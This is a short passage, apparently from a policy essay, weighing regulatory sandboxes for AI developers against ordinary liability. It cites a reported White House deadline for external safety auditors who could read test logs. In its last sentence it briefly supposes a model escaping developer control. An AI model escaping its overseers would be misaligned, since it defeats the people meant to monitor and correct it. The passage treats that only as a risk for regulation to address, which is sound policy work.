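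This objection is strongest when a developer would otherwise test the same model abroad or in secret. But a developer that stays out of a sandbox in the same country still faces the ordinary fines and lawsuits, so the exclusions don't take away any protection it already had. The regulator does lose the information the developer would have shared, but this matters less if the regulator has other sources. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors can read the test logs and must report what they find, regulators won't need to offer as much relief to learn about an escaped model.
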